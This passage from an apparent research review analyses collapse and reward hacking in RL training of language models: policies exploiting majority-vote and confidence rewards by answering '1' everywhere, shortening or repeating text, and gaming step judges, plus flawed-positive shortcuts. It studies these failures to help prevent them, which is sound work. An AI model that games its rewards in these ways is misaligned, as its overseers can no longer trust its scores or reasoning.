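Average accuracy climbs to the majority-vote ceiling of 60%, which is the share of problems on which the most common answer was right at the start. A single sample is now as accurate as a vote used to be, though the policy has learned nothing new about any problem. The same training would lower the accuracy of a model whose right answer came a close second on most problems, because its ceiling would be below its starting accuracy.

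He and colleagues checked the theory by training on single problems with 1,024 rollouts per step. On four problems, the leading answer stayed the same throughout, while its share rose from 7–15% at the first step to at least 98.5% at step 50. In another test, they trained on 25 problems one at a time with a confidence reward. The model's top answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on only three.

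If training sharpens the model's answers to each problem separately, average accuracy ends near the ceiling, which is near zero only if the model's most common answers were nearly all wrong to begin with. A model that falls far below its ceiling must have switched to wrong answers on many problems where its most common answer used to be right. Sharpening the answers to each problem separately cannot cause this switch, so training on some problems must be changing the answers to others.

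### The rise and the fall

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or outperformed training on real answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Then accuracy fell on all three while the vote-based reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts, but nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. A run that combined the most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems, before it collapsed.

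The five rewards they compared failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty declined slowly. The product of token probabilities made answers very short, because each added token lowers the product. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token answer scores 0.36 and a 200-token answer scores 0.00004. The two rewards that average over tokens led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict and raises the average. The spurious-feature explanation fits these last three rewards almost by construction, since their formulas favor brevity or repetition. It is less obvious what majority voting favors, apart from agreement. In *SPINE*, Wu, George and colleagues (2025) also saw answers shorten under majority voting as the reward rose and accuracy eventually dropped.

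Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, report that every unsupervised method they tried eventually collapsed on validation problems. They tested five rewards based on confidence, length or both, without a KL penalty. The starting model made a large difference:

- Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B improved greatly before collapsing, except under a reward that grew with the length of the output, which failed from the start.
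- A Llama model that had learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 improved slightly and then collapsed quickly.
- Llama3.1-8B, the weakest reasoner of the four, got worse from the beginning under every unsupervised reward.

Because of these collapses, the researchers stopped each successful run at its validation peak and reported that checkpoint's scores. Their best reward only penalized length and did not measure confidence or agreement. At its peak, it had raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy over six benchmarks from 41.0% to 63.1%, slightly more than training with real answers (62.6%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that the penalty helped by getting the model to finish its reasoning before it was cut off at about 4,000 tokens. Rewarding an incidental feature can therefore produce a large early gain, and even random rewards raise some models' scores for a time, so an early gain is weak evidence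 that a reward tracks correctness.

### Why more problems can be worse

He and colleagues found that training on more problems made collapse more likely when majority votes served as the answer key, although more data usually makes overfitting less likely. They trained on samples of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems for 600 steps each, with 32 problems per step. Runs with 128 problems or fewer were stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. With three random seeds, all the runs on 512 problems collapsed and none of those on 32 did.

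Every run processed 19,200 problems, counting repeats, so the policy trained on each problem 600 times when the set had 32 problems and about once when it had 16,384. The collapse therefore happened where training had the least opportunity to sharpen the policy's answers to any one problem, which is hard to explain by sharpening alone.

Wrong pseudo-labels were not enough to cause a collapse either. The researchers trained on 32 problems for which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was right, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. In a smaller experiment, they trained on six problems one at a time, mostly rewarding wrong answers, and the model began to answer two unrelated problems correctly. Training on some problems can evidently help as well as harm performance on others, so the majority-vote ceiling is not a strict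 limit for problems outside the training set.

He and colleagues suggest that a small set leads to local overfitting, in which the model memorises a few answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the policy trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of 0.057 from its starting point, about half that of the policy trained on 512. Training on a small set may also soon stop by itself, because the votes on the 32 problems quickly became almost unanimous and left little to update. Either way, the finding suggests that the method can be used safely to train briefly on the test problems themselves. When the researchers did this with the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and then stayed level.

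### Using the time to collapse as a forecast

The starting model affects how long a run lasts. To measure this, He and colleagues train a model on majority votes and record the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Reward accuracy is how often the vote gives the same reward as a real answer key would. They call this step the Model Collapse Step and propose it as a low-compute way to choose a model for ordinary reinforcement learning.

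In a test on seven OLMo, Llama and Qwen models, those that collapsed later when trained on their own answers gained more on AIME 2024 when trained with real answers. The step at which a model collapsed predicted this gain more accurately than pass@k did. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the seven models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. Finding these steps took 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models with real answers.

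The correlation is based on only seven models, which fall into two widely separated groups, so much of it could come from the difference between the groups. Measuring reward accuracy would also take at least a sample of real answers, because the researchers define it by comparing the vote with a real key, yet they describe the method as needing no real answers.

### Removing the wrong pseudo-labels

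The most direct way to test whether wrong pseudo-labels cause the collapse is to remove them, as Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics in three ways: with real answers, with majority votes, and with majority votes after discarding every problem on which the vote was wrong. The ordinary majority-vote runs improved and then deteriorated quickly, but discarding the wrong votes stabilised training. In the runs that collapsed, the pseudo-labels became steadily less accurate before validation accuracy fell sharply.

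This shows that the collapse in these runs depended on wrong pseudo-labels. Together with the stable run on 32 wrong pseudo-labels, it suggests that wrong labels do serious damage only when there are many training problems. It does not show how the damage spreads. If a model starts giving the same answer to every problem, that answer will be the wrong pseudo-label for most of them, and discarding wrong labels will stop it from spreading. The order of events is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the accuracy of the pseudo-labels is the model's own voting accuracy on the training problems.

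Discarding wrong votes requires knowing the right answers, so Wang and colleagues limit how many they need by obtaining real answers for only 20% of the problems. They choose the problems on which a correction would change the advantages most. Suppose the right answer in the group of eight above is 7. The vote gives the two correct rollouts an advantage of −1.29 each, whereas a real key would give them +1.73. The distance between the two lists of eight advantages is 5.3. If none of the eight had been right, a real key would make every advantage zero, and the distance would be only 2.8. Real answers are therefore most useful on problems where some rollouts are correct but outvoted.

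This method gave the largest gains in an idealised test that used the real answers to choose which problems to correct, while runs that corrected a random selection still collapsed. The practical version trains small classifiers to predict which votes are wrong and which corrections would matter. It also drops problems whose votes look unreliable but that are not worth labelling. With a 20% labelling budget, it consistently did better than plain majority voting.

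### Masking the answer

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 competition problems, using majority votes as the answer key. By the last 50 steps, the model was answering "1" to nearly every problem. Its accuracy on the training problems had fallen from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of those problems whose answer is 1. Its reward had risen from 1.354 to 1.996 out of 2, with one point for matching the vote and one for a readable format.

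The reasoning sometimes stayed correct even as the final answers got worse. In one case, the model had to find the sum of two numbers, a and b, that mark the vertical asymptotes of a curve. It solved the equation correctly and got a sum of −5/3, but then gave 1 as its final answer. Across the run, KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens.

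According to the researchers, raising the probability of a popular answer is the quickest way to increase agreement. Some parameters that favour a given answer token are the same for every problem. If "1" gets slightly more votes than other answers, training strengthens the parameters that favour it, so "1" becomes more likely on all problems and gets more votes. Their method therefore masks the tokens inside the answer box. It still uses the vote to score each rollout, but the update reinforces only the reasoning and the formatting around the answer.

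Training stayed stable for ten passes through the problems with the mask, but the collapse returned without it, even though the rest of the method, which also gives partial credit to minority answers and asks the model to compare pairs of solutions, was unchanged. The researchers then applied part of the reward to the answer tokens. Training remained stable at a quarter of the usual weight, but accuracy gradually declined at half and collapsed rapidly at three quarters.

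This experiment supports the spurious-feature explanation better than any of the runs with faulty scorers. The feature is easy to count, reward kept rising as it spread, and blocking its reinforcement prevented the collapse. However, the mask blocks the reinforcement of every answer, so the test implicates answer tokens in general rather than "1" in particular. The variety of answers also shrank at the same time as accuracy fell, not clearly before.

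A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, was more resistant. With plain majority voting, its score on validation problems rose from 76.3% to 79.8%, then declined to 75.1% without collapsing. With the mask, it peaked at 80.6% and ended at 80.3%.

### Removing what the problems share

A shared preference for one answer could also explain why large training sets are dangerous. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works this out in a simplified model. Each of N problems has two possible answers, plus and minus. The policy's preference on problem i, expressed as log-odds, is

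$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where uᵢ affects only that problem, v affects all of them, and λ is the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, v could be a liking for short answers or for a particular number. Each uᵢ changes only when its own problem comes up, which is 1/N of the time, but v changes with every problem.

If half the problems lean towards plus and half towards minus, their effects on v cancel, and each problem's preference sharpens separately. With three rollouts per problem, the average push on a problem's preference is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of plus. If chance shifts all the problems slightly towards plus while they are still undecided, the pushes towards plus strengthen and those towards minus weaken. They no longer cancel, so v moves further towards plus and the shift grows. Once the probability of the preferred answer passes about 79%, the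 effect reverses and a shared shift dies away.

Whether a run collapses depends on how much the shared shift grows before the policy settles on an answer to each problem. A larger training set gives the shift more time to grow, because the policy practises each problem less often and takes longer to settle. With λ = 0.1 and a starting preference of 62%, the theory predicts that a shared shift will grow 1.7-fold with 100 problems and about 170-fold with 1,000. In Ding's simulations, most runs were stable below about 540 problems and most collapsed above that number. This threshold is close to the one that He and colleagues found in a language model, but the resemblance means little, since the simulated threshold ranged from 60 to 5,750 problems with other values of λ.

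Ding then tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of neural network that language models use. Given six digits, it had to decide whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. It trained briefly on real answers, then on majority votes instead. In one version, the network processed each input twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one result from the other, which cancelled anything that pushed all answers the same way.

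None of the 168 runs of this version collapsed. Ding then restored a shared direction by adding an adjustable bias to the output. At the weakest of three strengths, 132 of 168 runs collapsed, and at the two stronger ones, 335 of 336 did. An ordinary network, which already has a shared direction, was more likely to collapse as the number of problems grew. In one set of runs, it never collapsed with 16 problems but always did with 512 or more.

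This is strong evidence that a shared direction can cause a collapse in a small network, but Ding also reports several limits. Measurements taken before training ranked the runs fairly well by risk but were poorly calibrated, implying an average collapse probability of 46% when 71% of runs collapsed. As yes-or-no forecasts, they were right in 71% of cases, slightly less often than always predicting collapse (73%). The theory also treats the links between problems as fixed, but in some networks they changed a good deal during training. Those changes don't explain every error, since one ordinary network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs although its links changed little.

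As a remedy, Ding added a bonus for keeping plus and minus balanced across problems. The ordinary network stopped giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance. The instability had moved to another shared direction, and the network had settled on an arbitrary rule that split the answers evenly. Ding counts a run as collapsed when its answers are lopsided, whatever their accuracy, so the networks in the 168 runs without a collapse did not converge on one answer but may still have become inaccurate. Ding did not test any pretrained language model. The masking experiment partly fills that gap, because parameters that favour one answer on every problem are a shared direction of this kind.

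### Is the collapse inherent?

He and colleagues conclude that the collapse is a fundamental limitation of rewards that come from the model itself, and that better engineering can only delay it. Their evidence is that all five rewards failed, and even the most stable settings eventually failed. They expect more from rewards that depend on an outside check, such as running a program.

Their theory explains why self-generated rewards might stop adding anything useful, but it doesn't imply that accuracy must then fall to almost nothing. It assumes that the leading answer to each problem stays the same throughout training, in which case accuracy approaches the majority-vote ceiling and stays there. That assumption fails in a run that ends with "1" for nearly every problem, because the leading answer has changed on most of them.

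The experiments with masks suggest that such a fall is avoidable. Ye and colleagues avoided it without using any real answers, and at the end of training their models scored almost as well on average as models trained with real answers. Wu and colleagues report stable training with a different method, which updates only the tokens where the policy was most uncertain and keeps that uncertainty within a set range. He and colleagues themselves found that reward accuracy stayed above 80% throughout majority-vote training in one model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1.

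None of these runs is long enough to show whether the method prevents collapse. Ten passes through 7,500 problems, at 128 problems per step, take a little under 600 steps, while the longest-lived run of He and colleagues collapsed at around 1,000. The two are about equal in problems practised, at roughly 70,000. The masked run clearly outlasted ordinary majority voting on the same data, but it may only have postponed the collapse. The reward still favours agreement, and a model could in principle learn reasoning that always leads to the same answer, though Ye and colleagues looked for rollouts converging on the same reasoning and found none.

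The evidence so far suggests that the collapse to a single answer is avoidable, at least in runs of ordinary length. It is more doubtful whether training on self-generated rewards can keep improving a model. A masked run several times longer, on the 17,000 problems that He and colleagues used, would test both questions better. Such a collapse may also be reversible, since some code models that collapsed under self-generated rewards recovered once researchers switched to true rewards.

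## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A reliable answer key prevents a policy from earning reward for a wrong answer, but not for a right answer that its reasoning does not support, because the usual check covers only the final answer. A rollout with a correct final answer and wrong or missing reasoning is called a flawed positive. None of the studies of flawed positives described here documents a collapse in accuracy, though flawed positives could plausibly cause one by spreading bad habits, since every token in them gets positive weight. Researchers have found large numbers of them in runs that improved slowly, levelled off or declined somewhat.

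### How common flawed positives are

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a solution a flawed positive if its final answer matches the key but at least one step is logically invalid. They sampled solutions to problems from DAPO-Math, a large mathematics dataset, using three models with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters. A fourth model, Qwen3-32B, then judged the solutions that had correct answers. They prompted it to check each solution paragraph by paragraph and return the number of the first paragraph containing an error, or −1 if it found none. The judge found errors in 20% to 40% of these solutions, depending on the model that produced them.

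The judge makes mistakes, but they probably do not distort the total much. On a benchmark with known labels, 85% of the solutions it flagged were flawed, and it flagged 91% of the flawed ones. The definition of a flawed solution matters more, because a strict reading includes any solution with an invalid step, even if the error is later corrected.

How often correct answers rest on unreliable reasoning also depends heavily on the type of question. Ding and colleagues read 20 correct answers per benchmark from a 32-billion-parameter model they had trained with ordinary rewards. They found unreliable reasoning in four of the 20 on AIME 2024 and one of the 20 on AIME 2025, but in ten of the 20 on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time on GPQA-Diamond but almost never on AIME, where each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

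### An early help and a later trap

When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-Math, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct rollouts with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. They had also found that these flawed positives were most common on problems a model rarely solved and much less common on problems it usually solved. If training had simply moved problems from the first group to the second, the share should have dropped.

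A constant share also means the number of flawed positives grows with accuracy. If accuracy rises from 20% to 60%, flawed positives triple from 6% to 18% of all rollouts, and sound solutions triple from 14% to 42%. Flawed reasoning therefore becomes more common without displacing sound reasoning.

To test whether the flawed positives did harm, the researchers retrained the model and gave every rollout flagged by the judge the same reward as a wrong answer. Accuracy on AIME 2024 improved more slowly at first but ended clearly higher than in the ordinary run.

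They conclude that flawed positives, which are correct answers reached by wrong reasoning, help early in training and hinder later. At first, the policy rarely writes a complete and correct solution, so a flawed positive may be the only rewarded rollout in its group, and shortcuts to the answer speed up the first gains. Once the policy can write sound solutions, flawed ones still get the same reward, so the reward does not favor sound reasoning over the shortcuts.

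FAPO tries to keep the early benefit of flawed positives, which are correct answers reached by flawed reasoning, while avoiding their later harm. It gives a sound solution a reward of 1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, so a flawed positive's advantage turns negative once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. With one sound, two flawed and five wrong rollouts, the mean reward is −0.5 and each flawed positive gets an advantage of +0.71. With four sound, two flawed and two wrong, the mean is 0.25 and each flawed positive gets −0.30.

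To make this practical, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on labels from Qwen3-32B. The 32-billion-parameter policy then scored 42.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 38.9% under ordinary rewards, and its average over six benchmarks rose from 51.0% to 54.8%.

A further test with the seven-billion-parameter policy casts some doubt on how much the early help matters. The researchers varied the point at which flawed positives start to get negative advantages:

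| When flawed positives start to lose | Score |
|---|---|
| Never (ordinary rewards) | 32.1 |
| Sound rollouts twice as common as wrong ones | 34.6 |
| Equally common | 36.8 |
| Half as common | 39.6 |

The earliest switch worked best. Flawed positives, which are right answers reached by wrong reasoning, may speed up early training, but a policy that gets less of this help does not seem to end up worse.

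The evidence that FAPO improves reasoning is weaker than the evidence that it improves accuracy. The policy was trained against a judge that had learned from Qwen3-32B, and Qwen3-32B was also used to evaluate the result, so the policy may partly have learned which errors these judges miss. Human readers found flawed reasoning in two of 40 correct AIME answers after FAPO and in five of 40 after ordinary training, but the sample is too small to establish whether FAPO improved the reasoning.

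Judging steps can also create a new shortcut. In another run, Ding and colleagues rewarded the proportion of steps that came before the first error. The policy learned to write only the steps it was confident about. Its accuracy rose early on and then stalled.

### The weight of a lucky guess

A lucky guess on a hard problem is often a rare success, so GRPO gives it a large weight. When rewards have only two values, the advantage depends only on the numbers of right and wrong rollouts in the group, n⁺ and n⁻:

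$$A^{+} = \sqrt{n^{-}/n^{+}}, \qquad A^{-} = -\sqrt{n^{+}/n^{-}}$$

A single success in a group of eight gets a weight of √7, the 2.65 given earlier, and a single success in a group of sixteen gets 3.87. When half the group is right, each success gets 1. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) call the part of this weight that comes from guessing "spurious advantage".

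A rewarded guess also changes the weights of the other rollouts. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) calculates the size of this error. Suppose that two of eight rollouts have the right answer, but only one reached it by sound reasoning. Both get a weight of +1.73, and the six wrong rollouts get −0.58 each. If the scorer had rejected the guess, the sound rollout would have got +2.65, and the guess and the six wrong rollouts −0.38 each. Rewarding the guess therefore reduces the sound solution's weight by about a third and penalizes the wrong answers more than it should.

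How many successes are guesses depends on the format of the answer. If the policy solves a problem by reasoning with probability p_r, and otherwise guesses correctly with probability p_g, its success rate is

$$p = p_r + (1 - p_r)\,p_g$$

On a question with four options, a policy that reasons out the answer 10% of the time and otherwise guesses at random succeeds 32.5% of the time, and 69% of its successes are guesses. By a similar calculation, Wang and colleagues estimate that guessing accounted for 53% of an untrained Qwen2.5-0.5B model's correct answers on AQuA, which has five options per question, and for 30% and 23% on two tests with four options.

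They also looked for guessable answers in the MATH training set, where the model has to write out the answer. They counted an answer as guessable if a random answer of the same type would be right at least 0.5% of the time. Of the problems, 56% had guessable answers, ranging from 69.2% at the easiest of five difficulty levels to 45.9% at the hardest. Guessable answers are therefore most common on the problems a policy is likely to solve first.

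This standard is generous, however. The largest group of guessable answers, whole numbers from −10 to 10, covers 24% of the problems, and a random guess in that range is right one time in 21 for those problems. Across all types of answer, weighted by frequency, random guessing is right about 1.5% of the time. A policy that always answered "2" would score 2.69%. The ten most common answers cover 20.6% of the problems, so picking one of them at random would be right only about 2% of the time. On written-out answers, blind guessing can explain very little of the 20% to 40% rate of flawed positives that Ding and colleagues found, so most of them must have come from partly correct work or from answers that the model recalled or recognised.

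Wang and colleagues then trained models with an alternative that gives every right answer the same weight, however rare it is, and adjusts the penalty on wrong answers so that the two sides balance. The average score over eight benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points higher than with GRPO for a model with 0.5 billion parameters (36.6% versus 34.2%), and 1.0 point higher for one with 3 billion (43.8% versus 42.8%). These averages come from the best checkpoint of each run.

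The smaller model gained mostly on multiple-choice tests, as the argument predicts, while its score on MATH-500 fell from 56.6% to 53.6%. But its largest gain, 6.3 points on SAT mathematics questions, seems to amount to four questions, since every reported score on that test is a multiple of 1/64. The change also reduces the weight of every rare success, including those that weren't guesses, and gives more influence to problems that the policy already solves often. The experiment therefore shows that another weighting did slightly better on average, but only suggests that guessing was the reason.

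### What human readers found

*Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with its own variant, RoAR, which gives a correct rollout a bonus if its reasoning resembles that of the other rollouts for the same problem. The comparison used 100 problems that four trained models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, had all answered correctly. A human annotator labelled each solution as valid, self-corrected or spurious without knowing which model had written it. Under GRPO, 32% of the solutions were spurious, compared with 18% under RoAR and 27% and 37% under two other variants.

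The label "spurious" here covers guesses and any false claim left uncorrected in the solution, even one in an unnecessary check. One GRPO solution correctly found that the minimum of an expression was 64. It then checked this result with the wrong formulas, got 203.5, described that as "way less than 64", and still gave 64 as its answer. The annotator labelled it spurious because the mistake was never corrected, although the first derivation was sound. Many spurious solutions may therefore have reached the answer by sound reasoning and then added something false.

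The 14-point difference is about 2.3 standard errors if one ignores that both models were given the same problems. With four-billion-parameter models, the rates were 36% and 29%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-6.1 Sol, applying the same guidelines to the smaller models' solutions, also found fewer spurious solutions under RoAR (35%) than under GRPO (42%).

The choice of audited models may have favored RoAR. Son and colleagues trained each version with three random seeds. At the smaller size, RoAR was 6.0 points more accurate than GRPO with one seed, 0.1 points more accurate with another and 0.9 points less accurate with the third. The audited models appear to come from the seed with the 6.0-point lead. The audit also left out the model before training, so it cannot show whether GRPO made spurious reasoning more or less common.

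The audit's 32% is the share of whole solutions with at least one unresolved error, so it cannot be compared directly with the 6.6% in *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is a share of individual steps. Yu and colleagues sampled answers to 500 MATH problems from a policy trained with GRPO. A language model split each answer into small steps and judged each one separately, without knowing whether the final answer was right. In the correct answers, 6.6% of the steps were wrong. If each step had a 6.6% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a solution with six steps would contain an error 34% of the time. Real errors cluster, and the two studies used different models and problems, but the results are compatible.

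The step-level figure also shows that little of a typical rewarded solution is wrong, so most of the tokens that receive positive weight belong to correct steps. Penalising correct steps is a more common mistake than rewarding wrong ones. In answers that were wrong overall, 51.5% of the steps were correct, and GRPO penalised all of them.

One can also look for lucky answers without judging the reasoning. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) cut off each rollout's reasoning after 90% of its length and had the model finish it several times. If the reasoning had already established the answer, nearly all the continuations should succeed. For short correct rollouts on hard problems, only 74% of continuations did. Longer rollouts were more reliable. This suggests that the common practice of giving extra reward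 for short rollouts to save computation also rewards luck.

Qian and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model using the average success of eight continuations as the reward for each rollout. Accuracy on AIME 2026 reached 95.4%, compared with 91.5% under GRPO. The gain over GRPO was only one point with a Qwen model of the same size. GRPO had also improved on the starting model in both cases.

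### Must outcome rewards reinforce shortcuts?

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, who train models to answer medical questions, argue that rewarding only the final answer necessarily reinforces shortcuts. They divide an output into a rationale r and an answer a. The probability of the output for a question x is then the product of two factors:

$$\pi(r, a \mid x) = \pi(r \mid x)\;\pi(a \mid x, r)$$

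Zhou and colleagues define a shortcut as a rationale that does not logically lead to the right answer, although the model still gives that answer because it has learned to associate it with questions of this kind. The reward for the answer multiplies the gradients for both the rationale and the answer, and it is the same whether the model derived the answer from the rationale or merely wrote it afterwards. So whenever a right answer follows a shortcut, the update makes the shortcut more likely too. They present this result as a theorem.

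The argument is correct about a single rewarded rollout, but it does not follow that shortcuts become more common over the course of training. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so the various kinds of rewarded reasoning compete with each other. In the simplest model, the policy has one adjustable score for each kind of reasoning. The average update to the score of kind k is proportional to

$$\pi_k\,(q_k - \mu)$$

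where π_k is how often the policy uses that kind of reasoning, q_k is how often it leads to the right answer, and μ is the policy's average success rate on the problem. Training raises the score of a shortcut only if the shortcut succeeds more often than average. This holds whether or not the algorithm subtracts the group mean, since subtracting it reduces noise without changing the average direction.

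Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, use the same kind of comparison to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Let sound reasoning reach the right answer with probability α and flawed reasoning with probability β, and let p_c be the share of rollouts whose reasoning is sound. In a large group, the expected advantages under GRPO are

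$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, sound reasoning gains on average and flawed reasoning loses. The flawed rollouts that happen to be right do get positive advantages, but those that are wrong outweigh them.

The main weakness of this theorem is that it treats all flawed reasoning as one category. Suppose that 30% of the rollouts for a problem are sound and succeed 90% of the time, while the other 70% are flawed and succeed 20% of the time. The policy's average success rate is then 41%, and about a third of its correct rollouts are flawed positives, close to what Ding and colleagues observed. Now divide the flawed rollouts into two kinds:

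| Kind of reasoning | Share of rollouts | Success rate | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30% | 90% | +1.00 |
| A reliable shortcut | 10% | 80% | +0.79 |
| Other flawed reasoning | 60% | 10% | −0.63 |

Flawed reasoning as a whole has a negative expected advantage (−0.43), as Wen and colleagues' theorem implies. But the reliable shortcut gains almost as much as sound reasoning, as Zhou and colleagues warn. Both effects can occur in the same run.

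The example also suggests why shortcuts might limit progress without destroying it. As sound reasoning spreads, the average success rate rises, and once it passes 80%, training begins to discourage the shortcut. A shortcut that succeeds as often as sound reasoning is never discouraged in this way, so it can persist indefinitely. Once every rollout for a problem has the right answer, that problem produces no more updates, however poor the reasoning.

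Other assumptions of the theorem are open to question. It treats each problem separately, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. A habit of guessing that earns reward on easy problems could spread to hard ones, much as a popular answer did in the runs with majority votes. The theorem also does not cover problems outside the training set. A policy that has memorised the answers to its training problems gets them all right but fails on any others.

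The evidence on whether training favours sound reasoning is mixed. Wen and colleagues had a language model check the reasoning of a trained 32-billion-parameter model and of its base model. They counted a sample as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and the trained model did better at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They also found, using checkpoints from a similar run, that reasoning began to improve early in training.

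The steady 30% share in Ding and colleagues' run is harder to explain. In the example above, if sound reasoning rose from 30% to 60% of rollouts and the success rates stayed the same, the flawed share of correct rollouts would fall from 34% to 13%. For it to stay at 34%, flawed reasoning would have to succeed 70% of the time instead of 20%. Training may make flawed reasoning better at hitting the answer. Alternatively, new flawed positives from problems the policy is only starting to solve could replace old ones that disappear, or the judge could be wrongly marking a fixed proportion of sound solutions as flawed. Telling these explanations apart would require following the same problems through training.

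### Slower progress and fragile answers

Shortcuts are likely to do more damage in medical questions, because many are multiple-choice and symptoms often go together with particular diagnoses. Zhou and colleagues took 500 questions that both a GRPO model and their own model had answered correctly, and asked three experts to classify the rationales. The experts judged 45.0% of the GRPO model's rationales to be shortcuts, by majority vote. Yet GRPO had not reduced the model's average accuracy over three benchmarks, which was 64.3%, up from 63.9% before training. The researchers do describe the accuracy curve during training as unstable, with sharp spikes.

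The shortcuts became clearer when the researchers added irrelevant symptoms and other noise to the questions. Accuracy dropped by 13.3% for the original model, by 15.3% after GRPO and by only 3.8% after training with their method. Most of the fragility therefore predated reinforcement learning, and GRPO made it slightly worse.

The method, also called CARE, rewards a right answer only if the model can reproduce it from the rationale without seeing the question. It also filters out rollouts that the policy found unusually likely or unlikely, and retrains on good rollouts from earlier steps. The improvement could come from any of these three changes. The rationale test also has a loophole, since a rationale that simply names the diagnosis would pass.

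Of these runs, one in FAPO came closest to a collapse. Ding and colleagues mention a "notable performance drop" late in training under ordinary rewards, which did not occur when they penalised flawed positives. This fits the prediction that withholding reward from a harmful feature prevents a fall. But the drop was a decline from a peak. The penalty also applied to every kind of flawed reasoning at once, so the result does not identify a particular feature that was spreading.

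These results also make it harder to identify the cause of a collapse by examining the rewarded outputs. If a quarter or more of the correct rollouts in a healthy run contain bad reasoning, finding bad reasoning just before a collapse is weak evidence that it caused the collapse. A researcher would need to show that a particular flaw had become more common than in a comparable run that stayed stable.

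## Training on successes only, and on a single flawed example

Showing that a feature of the rewarded outputs caused a collapse requires a comparison in which little else changes. Several groups have made such comparisons by training without the failed rollouts, without the successful ones, or on only one problem. Their results are also relevant to why most GRPO runs do not end in stock phrases and formatting, even though GRPO gives every token in a successful rollout the same credit.

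### What failed rollouts cancel

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, propose that the failed rollouts prevent this. ("Critic-free" algorithms, such as GRPO, don't use a second network to estimate how promising each partial answer is.) Right and wrong answers to the same problem share much of their wording. Training makes this wording more likely when it appears in a right answer and less likely when it appears in a wrong one, so the effects cancel. Wording that is more common in the right answers is still reinforced.

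The argument takes one line of algebra. Let mᵢ measure how strongly rollout i carries some feature, for example 1 if it contains a certain phrase and 0 if it does not. The net push on the feature is the sum of the advantages weighted by mᵢ. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, subtracting the group's average m̄ from every mᵢ changes nothing:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, m_i = \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,(m_i - \bar m)$$

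The right-hand side is G times the covariance of the advantage with the feature's presence. A feature therefore gains only if it is more common in the rollouts with higher advantages.

In a group with two right and two wrong rollouts, each right rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.

| Where the phrase appears | Net push, all four rollouts | Net push, right rollouts only |
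|---|---|---|
| Both right, both wrong | 0 | +2 |
| Both right, one wrong | +1 | +2 |
| Both right, neither wrong | +2 | +2 |
| One right, one wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Neither right, both wrong | −2 | 0 |

Without the wrong rollouts, the first three phrases all get +2, so the update reinforces a phrase found only in the right answers just as much as one that appears everywhere.

The cancellation is exact only if the phrase affects the parameters in the same way wherever it appears. It also depends on how the algorithm treats length. The standard GRPO objective divides by each rollout's length, so a phrase in two 100-token right answers and two 1,000-token wrong ones gets a net weight of 2/100 − 2/1,000 = +0.018 instead of zero. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used a version that weights all tokens equally. Some newer algorithms sample only one rollout per problem, and *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) notes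 that they lack this cancellation within a problem.

The formula may also explain a result in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026). GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose rollouts are all correct, so the researchers added artificial failures. Averaged over eight benchmarks, failed solutions that a model had written in full worked better than correct solutions with the final answer replaced. If a correct and an incorrect solution differ only in the answer, the contributions of their shared text cancel, and the update can teach the model little except which answer to write.

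### Features that match success by luck

In a small group, some irrelevant features will coincide with success by chance. Suppose four of eight rollouts are right, and each rollout has a one-half chance of containing a certain feature, whether or not it is right. The chance that the feature appears in all four right rollouts and in none of the wrong ones is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256.

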